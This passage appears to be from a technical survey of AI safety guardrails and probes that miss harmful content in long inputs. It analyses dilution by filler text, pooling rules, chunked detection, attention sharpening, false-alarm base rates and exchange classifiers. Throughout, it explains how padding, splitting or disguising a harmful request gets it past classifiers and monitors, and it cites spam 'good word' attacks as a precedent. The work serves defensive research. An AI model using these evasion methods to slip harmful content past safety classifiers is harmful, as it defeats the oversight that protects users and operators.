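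Chen and colleagues measured how much of the last token's attention went to the harmful passage in six guardrails, averaged over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the filler's share rose. The share going to the fixed instructions around the text also fell slightly in most of the models, so the instructions don't explain the drop. A factor of 3 to 5 is small for a 128-fold increase in length, so the heads must strongly favour the passage. The softmax weight in the worked example falls by a similar factor, from 97% to 19%, though a real guardrail is far more complicated than one set of weights.

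When copies of the passage filled the whole text, the passage's share of attention was higher at 32,768 words than at 256. This is less surprising than it sounds, because without filler only the fixed instructions could compete for attention. Still, it suggests that length alone doesn't shift attention from the content to the instructions.

Chen and colleagues then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". As filler grew, the average margin fell in all six guardrails, and in several of them many harmful items ended up with negative margins. With repeated copies, the average margin stayed level or rose slightly in most models.

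Chen and colleagues say that recall did not drop in the repeated-copy test either, but across all 13 models it fell by 18 points. The six guardrails in this analysis may have held up better than the others. If they didn't, some of the loss must come from something these two measurements miss.

If falling attention causes the misses, attention, margin and recall should rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues checked this across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, using partial correlations to remove the linear effect of the logarithm of length.

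| Pair of measurements | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish a cause, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do. The link between margin and recall is close to true by definition, since the sign of the margin determines the verdict. The 48 points also come from only six guardrails, so after controlling for length, much of the remaining variation may come from differences between models. The same pattern would appear if better models attended more to the passage and also detected more harm, but for unrelated reasons.

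### A few heads supply much of the attention

Attention to the harmful passage was concentrated in a few heads. The top 5% supplied between 28% and 52% of that attention, depending on the guardrail.

To identify heads that reliably favour the passage, Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per passage token by its attention per filler token. The 148 in the worked example corresponds to this ratio. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each of the eight lengths and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. They still favour the passage in long texts, but at 32,768 words they give it only 3% to 15% of their attention on average.

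Chen and colleagues also examined the general-purpose models from which developers had made the six guardrails. The heads ranked in much the same order in both, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.96, but at the longest length the guardrails' top heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as those in the original models. Guardrail training therefore seems to strengthen heads that already find relevant text, rather than build new ones for harm. This helps, but evidently not enough to offset 32,000 words of filler.

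### Experiments that change the attention

Two experiments provide better evidence about causes because Chen and colleagues changed what the guardrails could attend to and then measured recall again. Both used harmful items of about 8,000 to 32,000 words.

In one experiment, researchers hid all the filler, leaving only the harmful passage and the fixed instructions visible. The guardrails' recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, the guardrails flagged 24.0% of items. Since the passage stayed the same, the rise in recall supports the claim that surrounding text causes misses.

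Hiding the filler removes both dilution and extra length, so this experiment doesn't show which one weakens detection. The comparison with random filler can't separate them either, since a guardrail given only harmless text has nothing to detect. The 24% is puzzling because the filler had already passed a screen by several guardrails. Perhaps the unusual masked input pushes some verdicts towards "unsafe". If so, part of the 22-point gain could come from the masking rather than from better detection of the harmful passage.

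The other experiment tested attention more directly. Chen and colleagues multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8 in the selected 5% of heads, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively, with gains in all six guardrails. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is the best evidence that attention to the passage affects the verdict, because the filler and the length stayed the same and larger changes had larger effects. But even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. One possible reason is that the experiment changed attention only at the last token, while filler also affects how the model processes the earlier tokens.

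The random heads are also a rather weak comparison, because most heads give the passage little attention and multiplying that amount by 8 changes little. A stricter test would have used heads that give the passage equally high attention but have no special preference for it. The experiment also included no harmless passages, so it is unclear whether the extra attention made the guardrails better at recognising harm or just more inclined to answer "unsafe". Chen and colleagues later developed attention sharpening, a fix that strengthens the same heads without needing to know where the passage is.

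The evidence suggests that filler helps cause classifiers to miss harmful passages, and that attention in these heads plays a smaller causal role. It doesn't show that diluted attention explains most of the misses.

### Pooling in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules for probes that detect cyberattack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts but also tested them on long ones, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. The table gives the error rates on long inputs.

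| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Softmax attention, with long training texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

As the arithmetic predicts, the mean and softmax attention missed nearly all attacks and raised almost no false alarms. The error rates Kramár and colleagues report show that the attention probe flags too little on long inputs, although they write that it flags too much. Their description fits the exponential moving average much better.

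The attention probe did well on short prompts, missing 10% of attacks. Those prompts were under 10,000 tokens long, so training only required a relevance advantage large enough for such lengths. To keep the same weight on a passage as the filler grows from 10,000 tokens to 900,000, that advantage would have to increase by 4.5. Without the increase, the passage in the worked example would hold less than 1% of the weight, and the pooled score would be −0.96. The threshold was also set using short prompts, so nothing in the set-up corrected for the drop.

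Training on long texts solved the problem without any change to the pooling rule, so softmax attention can cope with such lengths if the training data include them. But it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the specialised chips Google uses, so Kramár and colleagues had to move data in and out continually. They therefore looked for a pooling rule that would work on long texts after training on short ones.

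The MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens. It takes each head's highest score anywhere in the text and adds these maxima together. This nearly eliminated misses but flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. Each head adds its own accidental maximum to the total, so more heads can increase false alarms. However, results for this family of probes also varied a lot between training runs.

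Switching to the maximum only after training was worse than using it throughout. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with softmax attention, then replaced the weights with a maximum for the test, and the probe flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. During training, a high score on a token with almost no weight barely affects the result, so training does little to lower that score. The maximum ignores the weights, so it can pick that token.

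The probe they selected for further work combines attention with rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

pooled score = highest value, over all windows, of (sum of aⱼ′sⱼ) / (sum of aⱼ′)

Here aⱼ′ is the attention weight of token j, and both sums run over the ten tokens in one window. Filler outside the window does not affect the average, so the passage is averaged with at most nine other tokens instead of nearly a million. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for plain attention, and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. These results are close to those from training on long texts, but required a fraction of the training compute.

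Small differences between the best designs mean little. Nearly all the miss rates correspond to whole numbers out of 231 attacks, so 3.0% would be seven misses and 1.7% four. The choice of threshold matters more. When Kramár and colleagues set it with less weight on missed attacks, the same rolling-means probe flagged only 0.4% of long harmless prompts but missed 10% of the attacks. Plain attention missed 92% under that setting, so the new design's advantage doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

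The selected probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of unrelated short prompts, compared with 0.3% for plain attention, which could outweigh the benefit for an operator whose traffic is nearly all short. On 12 public classification tasks that did not train on short texts and test on long ones, the softmax probe matched or slightly outperformed the rolling-means designs. Those tasks used a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and did not involve cyberattacks, but the results suggest that the newer rule helps mainly when real inputs are longer than the training data.

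An automated search reached a similar solution. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve an ordinary attention probe. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions. Over about 2,500 attempts, it produced designs built around maxima. The last one used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text, and it missed 4.8% of long attacks while flagging 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The search received feedback on some long texts, which favored moving away from softmax attention, but the team hadn't told it to use a maximum.

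Prompting a language model to classify long texts is an alternative to improving the pooling rule. When prompted to classify the same inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks and flagged 0.7% of long harmless prompts. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks. Both models use attention throughout, so their results show that attention-based classifiers can vary greatly in how well they find a small passage in a very long input.

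### Smoothing the scores

Anthropic's probes, like its earlier output classifier, can stop an answer at any token, so the highest token score in effect determines whether the answer is blocked. One misleadingly high score could therefore block a harmless answer.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. With the numbers from the worked example, one stray token at +4 among harmless tokens gives a window average of −0.69, which is below zero. A harmful passage raises the average above zero at its fourth token. The smoothing delays detection by only a few tokens because harmful text usually contains many suspicious tokens in a row.

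In operation, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which stores one number rather than the last 16 scores. The amount of smoothing depends on α, the weight given to the newest token's score. At 0.5, the value used in the Gemini tests, a single score of +4 raises the average from −1 to 1.5. At about 0.12, which smooths roughly as much as a 16-token window, the same score raises it only to −0.4. The weak smoothing at 0.5 may partly explain why the moving-average probe raised so many false alarms in the Gemini tests. Another possible reason is that Kramár and colleagues trained the probe with a plain mean and introduced the moving average only afterwards.

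Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training objective. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the conversation before it is complete. Two conversations may have the same harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards "50% harmful", because one conversation is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless".

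The training objective uses a softmax to give the most weight to positions where the smoothed score is highest. The probe can then score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless without a large penalty. In a harmless conversation, the objective most heavily penalises the highest scores, which would cause a false alarm. The softmax is used to weight positions during training, not to pool scores when the probe is in use.

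On about 7,000 conversations from human testing, the probe with neither change missed the largest share of harmful answers. Each change reduced the misses, and using both reduced them the most, to about 1.4%. All versions had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so the improvement didn't come from accepting more false alarms. But the team cut these conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides no evidence about inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

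### An earlier case in spam filters

Email filters had a related problem two decades ago. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied what happens when spammers add ordinary words to their messages. They tested two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled as spam or legitimate.

Both filters give every word a weight, add up the weights and compare the sum with a threshold. In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so words more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. Each such word lowers the sum by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains, so enough of them will always cancel even an obvious sales pitch.

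In the worked example, a sum would cross zero at 200 filler tokens, just as the mean does. The two rules differ when filler is neutral, because words with a weight of zero pull a mean towards zero but leave a sum unchanged. The effect of padding on a sum therefore depends on which words a spammer adds as well as how many.

Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 or fewer suitable words could get half of the previously blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum entropy filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Good accuracy on ordinary mail did not guarantee resistance to added words. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but some of its negative weights were much larger, so a single well-chosen word could offset more of the evidence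 that a message was spam.

Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests, especially when Lowd and Meek duplicated the newest examples to give them more influence. When the training data includes padded spam, the padding words lose some of their negative weight because they appear more often in spam. But the filter still adds up weights, so spammers can switch to other words and the operator has to keep retraining.

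In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) split each email into parts and classified it as spam if at least one part was spam. This is maximum pooling over parts of a message instead of single tokens, so harmless words in one part can't cancel the evidence in another. In their experiments, this filter withstood added words better than a comparable filter that scored the whole email at once.

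## Checking a long text in pieces, and what pieces miss

Guardrails can check a long document in parts, as the spam filter by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge did with emails. Some must do this because they can process only a short stretch of text at a time.

### Short windows

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Meta publishes two small classifiers called Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and both have a window of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. They detect only text that explicitly tries to override a model's instructions. The model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, and Meta's developer documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, both give this limit and advise developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. If a developer's software instead cuts the text at the limit, everything after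 about the first page goes unchecked.

Scanning segments in parallel saves time. Meta reports that on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, the larger classifier takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19. A text of 32,768 words, the longest in LongGuard, has about 43,000 tokens, or 85 segments. The larger classifier would take nearly eight seconds to check them one after another.

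### Chunked detection

The guardrails in LongGuard have much longer windows but miss most harmful passages in very long texts, so splitting might help them too. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version they call chunked detection. It cuts the text into consecutive pieces of equal length, runs the guardrail on each piece, and flags the whole text if the guardrail flags any of them.

Splitting a long text works by raising the share of harmful content in the piece that contains it. A 100-word harmful passage takes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece, so the guardrail's input more closely resembles the short texts it was trained on. The method needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, so an operator can use it with a guardrail available only as an online service.

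A cut can fall in the middle of a harmful passage. With 256-word pieces, this happens to a 100-word passage at a random position about 39% of the time. Overlapping pieces would reduce the problem but could double the number of checks, and Chen and colleagues didn't use them. Their results suggest that half a passage is often enough. They tried pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

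F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For texts of 32,768 words, the average F1 score of six guardrails was 40% without splitting and between 76% and 78% with it, depending on the size of the pieces. Even 64-word pieces, which cut up any longer passage, scored within about 2 points of the best size. Splitting didn't help with the shortest texts, of 256 words, where the guardrails scored 82.7% on the whole text and at most 81.9% with any of the four piece sizes.

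### Attention sharpening and the routing table

Chen and colleagues' other repair, attention sharpening, keeps the text whole and changes the guardrail's attention. Certain attention heads already give extra weight to the harmful passage. Sharpening increases that weight by dividing those heads' relevance values by a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1 before the softmax turns them into weights.

In the previous section's worked example, each harmful token had a relevance advantage of 5, which gave it e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a filler token. The harmful passage held 19% of the total weight among 32,000 filler tokens. Setting τ to 0.5 doubles the advantage to 10 and raises the ratio to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the passage holds 97% of the weight.

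Real guardrails gain much less than this, because the repair changes at most a tenth of the heads and those heads may favour things besides harm. For the longest texts, the best single setting raised the average F1 score from 40% to 56%, well short of what splitting achieved. Too much sharpening can also make results worse, as it did on 256-word texts when τ was set to 0.1 in a tenth of the heads. The method requires access to the model's attention, so it works only for guardrails with open weights.

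The best setting varies with length, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each guardrail and each method. Each table has 16 entries, one for each combination of eight lengths and two types of text (prompts and answers). Each entry holds the setting, which can be "do nothing", that gave the highest F1 score on the part of LongGuard the team used for tuning.

The guardrail first checks the whole text. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stands. Otherwise the system looks up the setting for that length and type of text in a table and runs a second check with it. Most of the benefit comes from splitting the text. Averaged over five test sets, splitting with one fixed setting raised the score by 20.4 points, and the full procedure added only 1.4 more.

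### Gains and computing costs

Three of the five test sets contain both harmful and harmless texts, and Chen and colleagues scored these by F1. The other two contain only harmful prompts, so the score is recall. The table gives each guardrail's average over all five sets, with the gains from routed splitting and routed sharpening in percentage points.

| Guardrail | Average score before | Gain from splitting | Gain from sharpening |
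|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Average | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The average gain from splitting is 22.1 points on the three sets that include harmless texts, almost the same as the overall figure. The other two sets could inflate the overall averages, because a system that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

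The gains are very uneven. The two Nemotron guardrails account for 13 of the 21.8 points. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from one test set, where 88% of its answers on the undivided texts were unreadable and splitting raised its recall from 11% to 100%. On the other four sets, it gained an average of 6 points. Splitting therefore fixes some formatting failures as well as some genuine misses. An operator benefits either way, but comparing the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" directly may fix badly formatted verdicts with less compute.

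PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard had little to gain because they already handled moderately long texts well. Both caught at least about 80% of harmful items at 4,096 words, and the typical text in four of the five test sets is no longer than that. PolyGuard gained 2 points on LongGuard's own test items but lost 0.5 and 2.2 points on the two sets of long answers. Qwen3Guard caught only a third of harmful items at 32,768 words, so Chen and colleagues' description of the two guardrails as "robust" needs qualifying.

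The routing tables, tuned on Wikipedia filler, also worked with other kinds of filler. Splitting the text raised the average F1 score by 24 points in chatbot conversations, 12 in program code and 17 in Chinese Wikipedia. Conversations had the largest gain but still the lowest final score, 71%.

Splitting multiplied the number of tokens processed by 1.4 for the shortest texts and 2.9 for the longest, while sharpening multiplied it by 1.5 to 1.8. Both methods usually process the text twice, and splitting also repeats the guardrail's instructions with every piece. Token counts probably overstate the computation that splitting adds, though, because attention compares each token with all earlier tokens in the same input. Cutting a text into 128 pieces therefore reduces the number of comparisons within the text to about 1/128. The guardrail can also process the pieces in parallel.

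### One false alarm in any piece

Splitting makes the guardrail flag more harmless texts. On LongGuard's held-out test items, the average false positive rate of the six guardrails rose from 17% to 29% with splitting and to 22% with sharpening. Precision fell only from 82% to 80% with splitting, but more than half of these items are harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. F1 can also stay high while false positives increase, because it ignores harmless texts that pass correctly.

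On one set of long answers, the false positive rate seems to have fallen slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. This is odd because the procedure keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the first check, so it can't correct a false alarm. The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts on harmless texts as false alarms, and many of those verdicts became readable once the texts were shorter. If so, the other comparisons may understate how many new false alarms splitting creates.

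The increase follows from flagging a text whenever any piece triggers an alarm. Suppose the guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors on different pieces are independent. A harmless text of N pieces gets through only if all N pieces do, which has probability (1 − f)ᴺ. Therefore:

whole-text false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a guardrail has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, its false-alarm rate on a whole text of 128 pieces is 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or about 12%. When the number of pieces (N) times the per-piece rate (f) is small, the whole-text rate is close to N × f. The latest guardrail from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Matching that on 128-piece texts would require an f of about 0.0004%, or one false alarm in 256,000 harmless pieces. To be 95% confident that a guardrail was that accurate, a tester would have to run it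 on about 770,000 harmless pieces and see no false alarms.

Published error rates for short-window classifiers are much higher. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard has 97.5% recall on English prompts at a 1% false positive rate. If that false positive rate applied independently to each of the 85 segments in the longest LongGuard text, the classifier would flag 57% of harmless texts of that length. A developer who follows the advice to split would need a higher threshold for long inputs, which would reduce recall somewhat.

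Errors in real documents are correlated, because pieces of the same text share a subject and a style. If one text in 100 is a security manual in which the guardrail wrongly flags 10% of the pieces, and no other text ever triggers a false alarm, the average rate is still 0.1% per piece. When each text has 128 pieces, almost every manual triggers at least one false alarm, so about 1% of texts are wrongly flagged, instead of the 12% expected if errors were independent. Correlation therefore reduces the number of texts wrongly flagged, but people who work with security manuals find almost all of them blocked.

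Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grow with the number of pieces. The last column of this table shows the false alarm rates expected if pieces triggered false alarms independently. The figures for the longer texts assume a false alarm rate of 2.6% for each added piece, calculated from the increase between one piece and four.

| Words | Pieces of 256 words | Measured false positive rate | Predicted if independent |
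|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2% | – |
| 1,024 | 4 | 20.8% | – |
| 4,096 | 16 | 27.8% | 42% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39.1% | 84% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45.4% | 97% |

The measured rate grows far more slowly than the prediction, as expected if errors are correlated. Some of the gap may also come from averaging each figure over six guardrails. The rate for a guardrail that already flags nearly every long text can't rise much further, and the rate for a less sensitive one may barely change. Still, 45% is a high false-alarm rate, especially since Chen and colleagues had already screened the filler for false alarms. At the longest length, using 512-word pieces lowered the rate to 35%, and using 64-word pieces raised it to 75%.

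### Harm that no piece contains

Splitting a long text works only if at least one piece looks harmful by itself. Ghorbanpour and Fraser object to checking one sentence at a time partly because it ignores how harmful content interacts with the text around it. Some harm exists only in the combination, just as six ordinary errands can add up to a surprise party. A guardrail that checks each piece separately can't detect this kind of harm, and a more accurate guardrail wouldn't help much if the pieces really are harmless by themselves.

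LongGuard can't measure this weakness because each of its harmful passages is complete on its own. Its routing procedure offers some protection, since the guardrail checks the whole text before the pieces. But that first check is least reliable on long texts, which is why the procedure also checks the pieces.

*AprielGuard* instead trains the guardrail to judge long inputs whole. ServiceNow argues that many risks emerge only across long documents or many turns of conversation, and that a guardrail should recognise manipulation that unfolds gradually. On ServiceNow's own long-text benchmark, the guardrail caught 96% of harmful content in one setting and 78% in another, with a false positive rate of 1% or less. However, ServiceNow made the harmful examples by inserting harmful content into harmless documents at various depths. A high score therefore shows that the guardrail can find an inserted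 passage, but is weaker evidence that it can detect harm that builds up over many pages.

A system can also keep the pieces but combine their scores more carefully. Suppose six related pieces each get a 30% probability of being harmful. With a threshold of 50%, none of them is flagged. If the six probabilities were independent, the chance that at least one piece is harmful would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. But the same calculation for 128 harmless pieces at 2% each gives 92%, so combining scores this way is useful only if the system can identify which pieces belong together.

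Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, use the structure of a text to judge its segments together. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) represents a document as a tree, joining small units of text into larger ones through relations such as cause or contrast (*Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing*, 2019). The tree can connect a claim to the sentence that explains it, or a quotation to the words that attribute it to someone. Zhang and Wan find these relations with an RST parser, score each segment with an existing guardrail, and then combine the scores by probabilistic inference over the tree.

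Zhang and Wan tested the method on several benchmarks with various widely used guardrails. They report that it consistently improved detection in long texts and significantly reduced false positives. The drop in false positives is encouraging, because lowering the threshold or flagging a text for any suspicious piece would have raised them. The relations could plausibly improve detection by linking parts of a harmful explanation, and reduce false positives by showing that an alarming sentence is a quotation or a warning. Like chunked detection, the method doesn't require retraining the guardrail.

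The method depends on the parser, and parsing discourse is difficult. *RAG-RST* (2026) tested a strong language model on pairs of text units. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.794 out of 1 at deciding which unit was more central and 0.738 at naming the relation between them. A long document contains hundreds of such relations, so some mistakes are almost certain. Training data are also scarce, as the standard English collection has only 347 training documents. The scores still come from separate segments, so if a disguise makes every segment look completely harmless, the tree has no weak signals to combine.

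### Reading the answer next to the question

The exchange classifier restores a different kind of context, the conversation that led to the model's answer. For example, if parents have agreed to call ice cream "the cold business", a listener will understand the reply "the cold business closes at six" only if they heard the earlier conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues' version scores text in two stages. Before the model answers, the classifier scores the prompt alone, like an ordinary input guardrail. While the model writes, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, using the full conversation as context. It stores the results of its earlier computation so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every batch. It still takes more compute than the earlier pair of separate classifiers, because it checks the output with a model the size of Claude Haiku, and the pair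 used a smaller model for that.

Scattered requests become easier to detect once the model starts to answer. The model has to combine the fragments to use them, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, it often does so in a form that resembles the ciphers their input classifiers had already learned to block. This may be why the exchange classifier needed no special training. The team gave its standard input classifier the answer as well as the input.

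The added context doesn't seem to have caused more false alarms. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the earlier pair, although the two systems protected different Claude models. But more context doesn't always help, as She and colleagues found with retrieved documents. An exchange classifier that reads a long conversation whole is subject to the same dilution as any other guardrail. An operator worried about both filler and scattered content could check the text whole and in pieces, but this would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

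### What concealment costs the model

Scattering or disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one concealment method and to 49% with another. Both methods split up the request and disguised the answer, and the model could reason before answering.

The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 49 points above that on plain questions. With one method it scored only 7 points above guessing, losing about 85% of its advantage, so someone who uses that method gets answers barely better than chance. With the other it scored 24 points above guessing, losing about half its advantage, so a substantial part of the model's knowledge is still available.

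That difference is the main reason not to rely on the loss of model ability caused by concealment as a defence. Cunningham and colleagues tested only two methods, and they expect attackers to find others that get past the classifiers while preserving more of the model's ability. Attackers can also choose the least damaging method they know, so an average loss over many methods would overstate the protection.

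The protection also weakens as models improve. Claude Fable 5 scores about 93% on the same questions when its safeguards don't intervene. If the milder method halved the model's advantage over guessing, the model would still score about 59%. It might score higher, since more capable models also tend to be better at decoding disguised questions.

An exam may also understate the loss, because long practical instructions are useful only if nearly every step is right. Ten independent steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed 60% of the time, but at 80% reliability they all succeed only 11% of the time. A moderate loss of accuracy could therefore ruin a long answer. The exam could also overstate the loss, because it counts one attempt per question, while a persistent user can ask again and check the answers against other sources. Neither method in the test used a disguise that makes sense only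 alongside the input, so Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how much ability a model loses under the kind of concealment the exchange classifier was built to detect.

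## False alarms when harmful requests are rare

When harmful requests are rare, nearly all of a guardrail's flags can be false alarms even if it flags only a tiny share of harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests and ten of them are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall flags nine of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless requests. Only nine of its roughly 509 flags are correct, a precision of 1.8%.

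The false positive rate in this example is close to that of Anthropic's latest published guardrail. The base rate of ten in a million is an assumption.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A randomly chosen request is both harmful and flagged with probability b × r, and both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − b) × f. Bayes' theorem gives precision as the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

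precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same result is easier to interpret as a ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags / false flags = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The last term, r / f, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful. In the example it is 0.9 / 0.0005, or 1,800, which is strong evidence. But the odds of harm were 1 to 99,999 before the flag, so they are only about 1 to 56 after it.

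Better recall barely improves precision. A guardrail that caught all ten harmful requests would have a precision of 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 3.5%, and reaching 50% precision would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 110,000.

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson argued that such a detector is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. For example, if a medical test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

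Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen users that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. That is twice the base rate in the chatbot example. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share would fall to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be correct even with perfect detection.

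In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events, where each event is ten log records. The hypothetical network produces 100,000 events a day, so this rate means about one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 a day, and Axelsson expected the one security officer on duty to start ignoring them.

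The standard of 1 in 100,000 is less certain than the formula used to calculate it. Axelsson called his base rate subjective, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. When he compared his standard with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He suspected that one test made the detectors look better than they were, because its harmless traffic resembled the traffic used to prepare them.

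The formula applies to chatbots unchanged, but Axelsson's standard may not, because his alarms went to a person, while a guardrail's flag usually triggers an automatic block. Blocking roughly 56 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped could be reasonable if a miss does more than 56 times as much damage as a needless block, which is easy to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon. The same ratio is much harder to justify if each flag takes an hour of a reviewer's time or counts towards banning the user.

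### Other base rates, and a second check

The table gives the precision of a guardrail with 90% recall at three false positive rates. The last row is for a balanced benchmark, where half of the items are harmful.

| Harmful requests per million | False positive rate 5% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.18% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 15% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 64% | 99% |
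| 10,000 | 15% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While harmful requests remain rare, a tenfold increase in their number raises precision as much as a tenfold cut in the false positive rate. The left-hand column also shows that a benchmark's precision can be very misleading. If 95% of a guardrail's flags are correct on a balanced test, only about one flag in 5,600 would be correct at ten harmful requests per million.

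A second check can improve precision a lot. Suppose another guardrail, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, examines everything the first one flags, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It also flags about eight of the nine harmful requests and five of the 500 harmless ones. Precision rises from 1.8% to 62%, while overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

Independence is a big assumption, though. The harmless requests that reach the second guardrail are the ones the first wrongly flagged. If the second also flags half of them, precision reaches only 3%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples could easily share that many mistakes.

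Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that different kinds of classifier share fewer mistakes. Scores from their probe and a fine-tuned classifier were less correlated than scores from two fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But they measured the correlation only on attempts to defeat the guardrails, so it is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

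In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the two together flag 0.05%. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what it receives. With so much traffic sent on, many of those requests must be easy ones, so this doesn't establish a 1% false positive rate on difficult cases. The second stage's decision also depends on the probe, whose score still counts for 55% of the final score.

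### What a production flag rate measures

Anthropic's first published guardrails initially raised too many false alarms for a public service. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, because the team had put robustness first. An improved version refused about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added just 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The team reduced refusals partly by permitting many more topics and resetting the thresholds.

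Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2026 system's flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment between December 2025 and January 2026. The classifiers scored real traffic, but their outputs didn't affect the answers.

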